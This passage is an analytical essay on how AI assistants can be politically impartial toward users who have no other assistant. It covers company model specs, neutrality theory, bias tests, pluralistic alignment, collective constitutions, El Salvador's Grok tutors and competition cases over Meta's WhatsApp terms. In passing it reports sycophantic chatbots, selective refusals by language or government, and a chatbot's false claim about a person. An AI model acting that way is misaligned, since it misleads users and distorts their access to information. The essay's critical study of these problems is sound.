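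One of OpenAI's examples resembles the question about roora. A user asks about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved reply explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. Another reply recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts, and OpenAI marks it as a violation. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT should explain the arguments about roora to the Zimbabwean mother without telling her to give it up.

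Deciding how much room each argument gets is harder. OpenAI wanted a view to receive attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but did not specify whose acceptance counts. Support for roora is presumably much wider in Zimbabwe than among all ChatGPT users, so the choice of population could change the reply. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

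Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to earn a reputation for fairness among people of every political leaning. Claude should favour balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals do with the public. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. Anthropic admits that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" and hopes for judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. On its website, Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but adds that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

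Both companies let businesses that build on their models turn off balanced answers. Anthropic's example is an app that gives one-sided arguments for debate practice. OpenAI's 2025 example is a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the company conceded that users might not know about the instruction. It was stricter about ChatGPT, where outside businesses must not introduce biases that stop people forming informed opinions. A phone operator that resells one of these models under its own name would have more freedom than outside businesses have within ChatGPT, even if its customers had no other assistant.

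Much less is public about Meta AI, although it is the assistant that WhatsApp-only users have. Journalists obtained internal Meta rules in 2025, and Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* covered what they allowed. For instance, Meta AI could create a picture of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not one of him attacking her. Such rules limit harm but give no guidance on treating two political sides fairly.

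Meta has described its political aims only in general terms. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. That August it made the conservative activist Robby Starbuck an adviser on political bias, after a Meta chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. An adviser from one side may notice errors that Meta's staff miss, but users need a published standard to hold the company to.

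OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on contested questions depend on the question, the instructions and how much people agree, not on whether the user has another source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives opposition to AI "concentrated in the hands of a few" as a core reason for having a Model Spec, but the objectivity rule is the same for users who have no alternative.

Anthropic does consider dependence. It wants people to trust AI only as far as that trust is warranted, which is difficult for someone who can't check an answer elsewhere. It also counts the availability of information elsewhere as a reason to provide it. For example, Claude may explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix partly because this is easy to find online. Taken literally, this reason is weakest for users who can't look elsewhere, though they most need an answer. Both companies let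 their models consider context, so a user who mentioned that she had only WhatsApp might get a fuller reply, but she would have to think of mentioning it.

### One question and three kinds of impartiality

Suppose a married woman in Harare asks an assistant whether she should have the contraceptive injection that is given every three months. She has heard that it makes women infertile, and her church forbids contraception. The assistant could try to be impartial in three ways.

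| What the assistant does | On infertility | On going against her church |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Declines to answer and suggests a clinic | Declines to answer |
| Gives balanced views | Reports the rumour and the doctors' denial side by side | Sets out the church's reasons and the case for leaving the decision to the couple |
| Follows expert consensus | Explains that the injection does not cause lasting infertility, though fertility can take months to return | Has no consensus to report |

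Refusal treats every view alike and is easy to understand. Fisher and colleagues rate it highly for safety and fairness, but poorly for usefulness and for users' freedom to get the information they want. Refusal may also not be neutral in practice. The woman came with a rumour and a church rule that both discourage the injection, and refusing to answer leaves them unchallenged. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "a form of agenda".

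A company's assistant may also answer a question for some users and refuse it for others. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a study which found that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Users who read both languages could get around the refusal, but those who read only Russian could not, and without another source they might not find an answer.

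Balanced views suit the question about her church, where people disagree about what matters. Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing several characters with different outlooks at once, because a single confident voice can make a disputed answer look settled. That could help her see that believers and doctors weigh the matter differently, though she would have more to read on a small screen. But the same balance would mislead her about infertility by making a false rumour look like a respectable opinion. The BBC addressed a similar problem in 2018, when it told its journalists that they did not need a climate change denier to balance a debate.

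Expert consensus is right about infertility, but it can easily go beyond what experts know. Doctors know that the injection is safe for most women. Advising her to have it also requires judging how much her church's teaching should count, which medical training doesn't settle. A good reply would therefore correct the rumour, mention the possible delay, and lay out the moral views without choosing one for her. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both support such a reply.

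A disputed election is harder because people also disagree about who the experts are. After Zimbabwe's election in August 2023, the electoral commission declared Emmerson Mnangagwa the winner and his main rival, Nelson Chamisa, rejected the result. Observers from the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, reported that parts of the process fell short of Zimbabwean law. An assistant should report all three positions and say who held each, because relying on the commission alone would mean taking the government's word.

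### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. The centre of the political spectrum is a position, so moving there means taking a side. Doing nothing tends to help whoever is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. Models learn from biased text and biased raters, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a lopsided answer in a particular case.

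The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality, and the distinction helps in judging this argument. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that he thought all three could not be achieved together. Procedural neutrality means making decisions in a way that can be justified without appeal to contested moral values. Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any side, and neutrality of effect means that no side gains followers as a result. Rawls considered neutrality of effect plainly impossible, because schools and other institutions inevitably shape what people believe.

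Honest information about the contraceptive injection, for example, will probably lead more women to use it, so its effect is not neutral, even if the developer had no wish to promote contraception. British law requires something like this neutrality of aim when it keeps broadcasters' own opinions out of their programmes. The impossibility argument therefore defeats a demand that assistants have no influence, but it does not defeat a duty to avoid promoting the owner's side.

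Fisher and colleagues' own reply is that neutrality comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They describe eight ways to approximate it, including refusal, giving all reasonable views, labelling slanted answers and treating all users alike. Another is to rely on many assistants with different leans. In their notation, if M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x) are the answers of n assistants to the same question x, a population of assistants counts as diverse when

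Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

where k is a chosen threshold. For a captive user n is 1, so the variance is zero and no positive threshold can be met. She has to get whatever neutrality she is going to get from a single assistant.

The same problem weakens another of their proposals, a "political nutrition label" showing a system's leanings and where they come from. A label helps most when people can choose between assistants. A user with no alternative could still use it to discount what she reads, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models sway even people who know about the bias.

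*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) gives a more exact target for a single reply. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, rejects training an assistant to have no effect on beliefs, because it would then lie to stop people changing their minds. He proposes "maximum equal approval" instead, where approval is the percentage of a side who would agree that a reply fairly includes their perspective. The assistant should give the reply with the highest approval among those that two opposing sides approve of equally.

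Suppose one reply about roora wins approval from 90% of the custom's defenders and 50% of its critics, while another wins 70% of each. If the two sides are equally large, average approval is 70% in both cases, but Stray's rule picks the second reply. A third reply that won 60% of each side would be equally fair but worse. Developers can measure approval, provided that they ask the people concerned, since ratings from Americans would reveal little about whether Zimbabweans felt fairly represented. Developers also need a separate rule about facts, because some people might approve of a reply about the injection only if it repeated the rumour.

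### Tests of even-handedness

Written rules alone don't show how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this. Researchers and companies have therefore begun to test political behaviour directly.

Fisher and colleagues tested several models on mostly American questions. When they asked for political opinions, GPT-4o gave a range of views in 99.3% of its replies. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side without flagging it in 8.1% of replies, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 21%. On universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. The researchers had already decided that human rights are not up for debate, and that decision determines whether such replies count as balance or false neutrality. GPT-4o also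 sorted the replies into categories, with 75% agreement in a small human check, so small differences between models mean little.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair requesting the same task from opposite American political perspectives. A model did well if it put equal effort and quality into both responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the grader, which is a reason to want an outside check, although two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. All these models are now old, so the scores can't be used to rank today's assistants.

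OpenAI released its own bias test a month earlier. It measured whether ChatGPT expressed personal political opinions, amplified a user's emotional language or covered contested topics one-sidedly. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a news article about the test, the company never defined "bias". A model could pass by sounding detached while relying on one side's assumptions about which facts matter.

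Tests built around American politics also miss disputes that matter more to many captive users. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, partly filled this gap with *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The Board asked models to write critical material, such as flyers and poems, about governments in different countries and compared how often they refused. It found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. An assistant can therefore treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still be less willing to help people criticise their own government where doing so is most dangerous.

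## The view that users or their communities should set the values

A developer that promises impartiality still decides which views are reasonable, whose opinions count and which questions have factual answers. Some researchers would hand those decisions to the people who use the assistant. Each user could adjust the assistant to her own values, or the people it serves could write its rules together.

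These proposals conflict whenever a user disagrees with the people around her. For example, the woman in Harare who wants to know about the contraceptive injection might have neighbours who mostly want the assistant to follow church teaching. If their rules bind the assistant, she may not get an answer, but if her instructions come first, their rules apply only to people who already agree with them.

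### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave definitions that most later work on the subject has adopted. One of these is *Overton pluralism*, in which the assistant presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The developer may add restrictions, for instance on safety.

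In *steerable pluralism* the assistant adopts a viewpoint on request. Given a question x and a viewpoint a, its reply M(x, a) should faithfully follow from a. *Distributional pluralism* concerns how often the assistant gives each answer. For a chosen population G, it requires that

P(the assistant answers y to x) = share of G who would answer y to x

Suppose the Zimbabwean mother asks again whether to insist on the full roora, and the country's adults are divided as shown in the table below. The percentages are invented.

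| View | Adults who hold it | Assistant that shows the range | Assistant told to answer as a women's rights campaigner | Assistant that matches the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on the full amount | 50% | Included | Left out | 50 replies in 100 |
| Accept a token sum | 30% | Included | Left out | 30 replies in 100 |
| Drop the demand | 15% | Included | The reply | 15 replies in 100 |
| Choose whichever suitor pays most | 5% | Left out | Left out | 5 replies in 100 |

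The assistant that shows the range omits the last view because, in this example, its developer requires at least 10% support. If 20% of adults held that view, the developer would have to include it or ban it as harmful to the daughter, and either choice would be the kind of judgement that users were supposed to make. Listing three views can also suggest that they have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues recommend telling the user how much support each one has, but note that models in 2024 did this badly.

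Steering an assistant toward a viewpoint works best when the viewpoint is specific. An assistant told to answer "as a Zimbabwean would" may present the most common view as the whole country's, although half the adults in the example reject it. A developer also has to decide which viewpoints to allow, since few people would want an assistant to adopt just any viewpoint, however hateful.

An assistant that matches the spread of opinion makes a strange adviser, because each mother gets one reply, in effect at random, and five in a hundred are told to pick the richest suitor. The result also depends on whose opinions the assistant matches. If 70% of its users worldwide would drop the demand, an assistant matched to them would give most Zimbabwean mothers a view that only a minority in their country holds. Matching the spread is more useful for simulating surveys than for giving advice.

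Sorensen and colleagues found early signs that ordinary training makes a model's answers match the spread of views in a population less closely. This is consistent with how training can turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certain reply. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake and colleagues (2024) disagreed, arguing that little diversity is actually lost. They found that training mostly removes irrelevant and unhelpful text and produces longer replies that combine what the untrained model would have said across several.

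*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the argument that long replies tend to include a few perspectives anyway. Lake and colleagues make a similar argument, and if they are right, reply length matters a great deal to a user who has no alternative.

An earlier method for presenting several views used a main model, several models trained on particular communities and often another to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views. That model should be cheaper to run, which would help a provider whose users pay nothing.

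### How well steering works

A user can steer an assistant by stating a viewpoint in the conversation or, in some products, by saving an instruction that applies to every conversation. The effect can fade, and Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that models told to play a character drift away from it significantly within about eight turns. A mother who asks at the start of a long chat for advice in keeping with her church could be getting the developer's default advice by the end, with nothing to alert her to the change.

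A steered model can also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a test of both whether models made the right decisions and whether they followed an organisation's values in making them. In one field, models were about equally accurate even though some followed the values much better than others. An assistant asked to follow a church's teaching might likewise get contraception right because it is cautious about medicine, which would give the user good reason to trust it when it later misstates the teaching on divorce.

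Steering is probably harder in languages with little written text. Models pick up a language's prevailing views along with its grammar. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has influenced so much of the available text. The developers may not have intended this. Shona has far less text than Chinese, so a few churches, newspapers and ministries could have produced much of what a model learns from. A user who asks in Shona for a feminist view of roora may get a stiff translation of an American argument, because the model's training data contains few arguments by Shona-speaking feminists.

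Most people probably never try to change an assistant's values. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that on a given day fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had been using a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The figure rose to 7% after ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. This is only indirect evidence, since picking a model differs from picking values. But a setting for values would be harder to understand than a choice of model, and people new to assistants might not know that they could change either. A provider that relies on users to steer the assistant toward their own values therefore still chooses the values most of them get.

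Users who do steer the assistant may use it to confirm what they already believe. Ghosh and colleagues describe 2026 research finding that overly agreeable chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users trusted these chatbots more, became more certain that they were right and were less willing to resolve a quarrel. High user ratings therefore can't show that steering serves people well.

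Defenders of steering can reply that asking for a viewpoint is different from being flattered. A mother who asks for her church's view knows whose view she is getting, and she can ask for the campaigner's view next. People have long chosen newspapers and preachers in the same way. But a captive user may have no other source where she would come across opposing views by chance. When giving a steered reply, the assistant could mention that other people see the matter differently, though some users would find the extra sentence annoying.

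### A constitution from a thousand Americans

If few people will set an assistant's values individually, users might set them together. In the best-documented attempt, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, had 1,002 American adults help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and then add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they could not implement through training, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

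Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement s by multiplying the share of each group g that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) scores a statement by multiplying its levels of support in each group. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would win an ordinary vote with about 76%, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

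They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The models were almost equally capable, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a broad knowledge test. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Public participation in writing the rules did not make the assistant sound more like the participants. The public model's answers resembled those of every American political group slightly less than the other model's did, by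 two or three percentage points, probably because it declined political questions more often.

Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The rest of the public constitution remained an experiment. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its new rules, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

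The exercise left out the people most likely to depend on a bundled assistant. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this screening had produced poor data. In a town where Meta AI is the first assistant most people have used, the same screening could exclude most users. For such communities, Huang and colleagues recommend teaching people about the technology first, allowing more time for discussion and adapting the process to local language and customs.

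### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI recruited more widely but gave participants less to do. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Around a third lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but all had to read English.

Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four replies to each and gave reasons. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

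OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposals for changing the rules, partly with the help of models. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the exercise led to new guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also did not train two versions of a model to compare, so the survey's effect on ChatGPT's replies is unknown.

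The people surveyed could suggest changes but had no power to make them. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it was less willing to alter its most basic rules than its defaults. It admitted that the heavy use of automation might weaken the legitimacy the survey was meant to provide. It also acknowledged that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggested it might offer several defaults based on different value systems. Having several defaults could matter more to a captive user than any change to the shared rules, if the company running her assistant let her choose among them.

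The Collective Intelligence Project has since run a series of online "Global Dialogues", each with about a thousand people from dozens of countries, including low-income ones. Participants discuss what they want from AI and vote on each other's answers. The dialogues include people whom the American exercise excluded, but participants give opinions and do not write rules for a particular assistant. Most countries also have only a handful of participants, too few to show how Zimbabweans divide over roora.

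*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal called Public Constitutional AI, in which citizens' assemblies would draft high-level principles that AI systems must obey. Members of an assembly hear evidence and argue with each other, whereas OpenAI's participants judged replies alone. An assembly is slower and more expensive, but it can consider how rules conflict, which neither company asked its participants to do.

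Researchers may simulate the public to save money. *Reflections and New Directions* mentions a dataset that uses 1,500 invented people to study pluralistic alignment. Invented people can help test a method, but the model that simulates them has the least information about communities with the least written text. A simulated trader in Harare also can't tell researchers that the rules misrepresent her.

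### Women and minorities in a community's rules

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that writing a constitution collectively involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The American exercise partly avoided this, because a statement had to do well in both groups. But Polis forms groups from people's votes, without regard to sex, religion or income.

How well such a score protects women therefore depends on how many of them take part. Suppose every man supports a rule that the assistant should tell wives to obtain their husbands' consent for contraception, and every woman opposes it. If women make up half of each voting group, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the rule fails. If they make up a tenth of each group, perhaps because men own most of the phones, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the rule passes easily. A small religious minority is in a worse position because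 it would be outvoted inside its group even if every member took part.

Organisers can recruit women and minorities separately and require each group's agreement. This gives every protected group a veto, so fewer rules pass, and someone has to decide which groups qualify. Requiring consensus also tends to leave the most divisive questions unsettled. A statement about roora would probably fail whichever side it took, and the mother would get the developer's answer.

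Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) satirize the whole approach in *Slurry-as-a-Service*. Their imaginary company sells an AI that chooses people to grind into food, and lets each community set the values the AI uses. One satisfied customer says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." Users who skip the values page get a constitution inferred from their purchases and from similar people. The company discards complaints and replaces them with answers from simulated residents.

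This view assumes that a community should adjust a system, but the community might prefer not to have one. Consultation can make a system look legitimate even when nobody asked people whether they wanted it. It can also strengthen harmful beliefs by treating whatever a community thinks as the standard. Both criticisms apply to a bundled assistant, which typically arrives without anyone consulting its users.

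But unlike the satire's machine, an assistant that explains farm prices and fevers is not built to kill people, and many users want one. Someone who will have Meta AI on her phone regardless is better off with some influence over its rules than with none. The satire is more persuasive as a demand that consultations let people refuse the product or bar it from discussing certain subjects.

A partial solution to the conflict between a woman and her neighbours is to let the community set the default and let each user depart from it in her own conversations, but let neither remove accurate information about health or legal rights. The woman in Harare would then hear about her church's teaching unless she asked otherwise, and would learn the truth about infertility either way. Some communities would correctly call the guarantee of accurate information an outside value and reject it. The argument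 for it is that the woman, not her neighbours, bears the consequences of a false answer. She would also need privacy, because a right to change the settings would do little for a woman whose husband reads her phone.

### El Salvador's choice of Grok

A government may argue that it already speaks for the community and need not consult it. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, announced an agreement with El Salvador to bring its Grok assistant to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years (xAI, 2025). Grok would tutor students, following the national curriculum and adjusting to each student's pace. President Nayib Bukele described the country as "a testbed for innovation". *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later said the schools got Grok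 free.

Other governments have made similar agreements. Singer (2026), a New York Times journalist, reported that Microsoft would equip and train over 200,000 teachers and students in the United Arab Emirates to use AI, and that 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan would get an education version of ChatGPT.

El Salvador's programme involves more than Grok. It began with ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI, and now aims to reach about 500,000 students, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). In March, the World Bank approved support for a related programme covering grades 2 to 11 (World Bank, 2026). Two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, are helping to develop the AI tools, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026).

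In June 2026, 1,198 students from 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools, which allows comparison with international results in reading, mathematics and science. Their scores were close to the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that the AI tutors were in more than 1,000 schools by September and that Bukele promised them to every public school within 18 months.

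The scores are weak evidence of Grok's own contribution. The pilot had run for a little over a year when Bukele announced the results in September, so it started before the agreement with xAI. Teacher training and new resources came with the tutors, and Bukele warned against crediting the AI alone. The World Bank added that the sample covered schools already in the reform and could not represent the whole country. The tests also covered reading, mathematics and science, so they can't show how a tutor handles politics or history.

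The choice of supplier matters most in those subjects. *El Salvador to use Elon Musk’s Grok in public education* reports that Bukele, whom critics accuse of rights violations, is leading a school reform that stresses discipline and bans "inclusive language". French authorities were investigating Grok at the time over alleged Holocaust denial. If a 15-year-old asks her Grok tutor whether the mass arrests under the state of emergency that began in 2022 were justified, the government has an interest in the answer, and Musk has publicly promised to change answers he dislikes. Ball and Hackemann write that his company realigned Grok to promote his political agenda, including claims of a white genocide in South Africa. xAI called teachers "collaborative partners" in its announcement, but did not explain who would decide how the tutor handles such a question.

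Some of these pupils have phones and data at home, so they can ask another assistant in the evening. In class they have to use what the school provides, and a seven-year-old is unlikely to look for a second opinion.

Bukele's supporters can point out that he won re-election in 2024 with about 85% of the vote. Elected governments choose textbooks for pupils who have no say, and few people think each child should pick her own. A government can also bargain with a foreign company far more effectively than a family can. Wa Nkongolo presents South Africa's approach to AI as an effort to keep control of the country's data and use the technology for the country's own development.

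The comparison with textbooks is weaker than it looks, because parents and journalists can read a textbook, and every pupil gets the same one until the next edition. A tutor's replies differ from pupil to pupil, and the supplier can change the model during the school year. In July 2026, for example, the company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5, which Musk described as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). An election also decides many things at once, so someone who voted for Bukele because of falling crime did not by that vote approve Grok's account of the arrests. El Salvador could address much of this by publishing the tutor's instructions and letting outsiders test its replies.

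### Tools that also serve censors

Ball and Hackemann warn that alignment methods can serve censors, and this applies especially to methods that make an assistant's values easy to change. They compare the stages at which someone could intervene. Filtering the text a model learns from takes enormous resources, but what the filter removes is gone unless someone puts it back. Further training takes fewer resources and makes a lasting but shallower change. Hidden system instructions take almost no resources, and a company can replace them in minutes.

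Steerable models and written constitutions make the cheaper methods more effective. The American exercise changed only the document and kept the training process the same, as a ministry would want to do. In 2024 China's internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy. Ball and Hackemann also cite reports of governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran intervening in models or trying to build ones that suit their political agendas.

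They do not want alignment research to stop, because it also prevents serious harm. They count a use of this research as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. Under this test, communities could still set a tone, respect a religion or favour local customs, but a tutor could not hide the arrests from Salvadoran pupils, even if most voters approved.

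One could reply that censors hardly need research on pluralism, since Chinese companies already filter training text with lists of forbidden keywords. Written rules may make censorship easier to detect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than thousands of choices by anonymous raters. Written rules help only if the developer publishes the ones it really uses, including the system instructions, and someone outside the government can check the assistant's replies against them.

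Letting users steer the assistant does not solve the problem either, because developers normally train assistants to put the instructions of the company running the service above the user's. If a pupil asked her tutor for the strongest case against the arrests, a system instruction to avoid the subject would usually override her request.

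## The view that the monopoly itself must end

A company that lets users write its assistant's rules can rewrite those rules a month later, and users with no alternative have to accept the new version. Some critics conclude that no behavioural specification, however fair, makes a sole assistant acceptable. They want people to have a second assistant they can afford to use.

Suppose Meta AI always gave the Zimbabwean mother a balanced answer about roora. That would satisfy someone who asks only for impartiality, but a critic of the monopoly would still object that Meta can change the model overnight and that she would have nothing to compare the new answers with. Some philosophers think such dependence wrongs her even if Meta never takes advantage of it, but the practical objection requires only a real chance that the answers will get worse.

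### India's ban on content-based data prices

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) acted on a similar worry about websites. Its regulation of 8 February 2016 barred operators from charging different prices for data according to the content a customer used. This led Facebook to withdraw Free Basics in India. The regulation exempted emergency services and operators' closed networks, and operators could still give data away if customers could use it on the whole internet.

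TRAI argued in a memorandum that because most Indians were not yet online, an operator that chose which sites to discount could shape what millions of newcomers took the internet to be. Such discounts might do little harm in a country where most people were already online. TRAI also thought that customers often knew too little to judge what a limited package left out, and that small websites could not match the deals large companies made with operators. It considered reviewing tariffs one at a time, but decided that this would create uncertainty and favour companies with money for lawyers.

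Besides Free Basics, the regulation stopped a plan by the operator Airtel to let companies pay for their customers' data. It also ended the cheap data packs that Indian operators had been selling for WhatsApp or Facebook alone.

Internet subscriptions rose from about 343 million in March 2016 to about 637 million three years later, although defenders of free access had warned that a ban would keep poor people offline. In September 2016 Reliance Jio opened a 4G network with months of free calls and data, and its rivals cut their prices to keep up. By TRAI's figures, a gigabyte of mobile data cost about 226 rupees on average in 2015 and about 12 in 2018. The ban did not cause these changes, since Reliance had been building its network for years, but it meant that operators competed over data people could use for anything.

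The regulation still limits how companies can promote assistants in India. Jio can give away Google's AI Pro plan, because a subscription is not a data tariff, but it could not make data free for Gemini while charging for data used on ChatGPT. Google and Cassava's plan to let Africans use Gemini without using up their data would probably be illegal in India.

A similar ban would be riskier in a country without a carrier like Jio. In Zimbabwe it would end Econet's 50-cent weekly WhatsApp bundle, and Econet would have to decide whether to sell anything else at that price. It could afford to, since it charges several times more per megabyte for WhatsApp than for general data. But unless the regulator ensured that a small general data package replaced the bundle, some people could lose the only connection they can afford.

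### Italy's order

India's regulation applies to operators, so it cannot stop the owner of an app from shutting competitors out. Competition law sometimes can, because it limits how a dominant company may use its power in one market to gain an advantage in another.

Italy's competition authority opened a case in July 2025, three months before Meta announced its ban on rival assistants. The authority suspected Meta of abusing WhatsApp's dominance by building Meta AI into the app, a practice lawyers call tying. *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* (2025), a Wolters Kluwer competition law blog post, lists four requirements for unlawful tying under EU law. The two products must be distinct, the company must dominate the market for the first, customers must have no way to get the first without the second, and the arrangement must be capable of excluding competitors.

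WhatsApp users could ignore Meta AI but could not turn it off. Defenders of Free Basics thought that an offer does not coerce people who are free to ignore it. The European Commission took a different view in an earlier case about Facebook Marketplace, holding that a company can coerce customers even if they don't have to use the added product.

After Meta announced its new terms, the Italian authority widened the case and, in December 2025, ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy during the investigation. The authority issued this temporary order, called an interim measure, because it feared that Meta would shut competitors out of a young market before a final decision. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* treated the terms as an escalation of conduct that already looked abusive. Meta called the order flawed, arguing that chatbots strained systems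 it had not designed for them and that AI companies could reach people through app stores and websites.

Meta complied by exempting users with Italian phone numbers. A Zimbabwean nurse in Milan with an Italian number could message any assistant that returned, but her mother in Harare could not. Meta charged providers about 6.9 US cents per reply in Italy until May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*.

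### Brazil's order and Meta's defences

Luzia and Zapia, two companies that offer assistants on WhatsApp, complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, in November 2025. They accused Meta of inviting AI developers onto its platforms, launching its own assistant and then excluding the other developers. They said WhatsApp is on 99% of Brazilians' smartphones and that 97% of those people open it every day or almost every day.

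On 12 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to take full effect, CADE's investigators ordered Meta to suspend it. The penalty for disobeying was 250,000 reais (roughly US$50,000) a day. CADE also opened an inquiry into whether Meta's terms could leave WhatsApp users with Meta AI as their only option.

Meta appealed, and Gomes (2026), the commissioner in charge, reviewed its defences in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*. Meta argued that chatbots had put unexpected demand on WhatsApp's infrastructure and that their users kept asking Meta for support. It also complained of free-riding. WhatsApp did not charge businesses for replying to customers, because it expected those businesses to buy marketing and other messages too. An assistant does little except reply, so it could use the network heavily and pay nothing.

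Meta's remaining defence was that people could reach the chatbots elsewhere. It had offered to let developers send an automatic message for three months, directing users to the developers' own apps and websites. Those alternatives do not help someone whose data package covers only WhatsApp.

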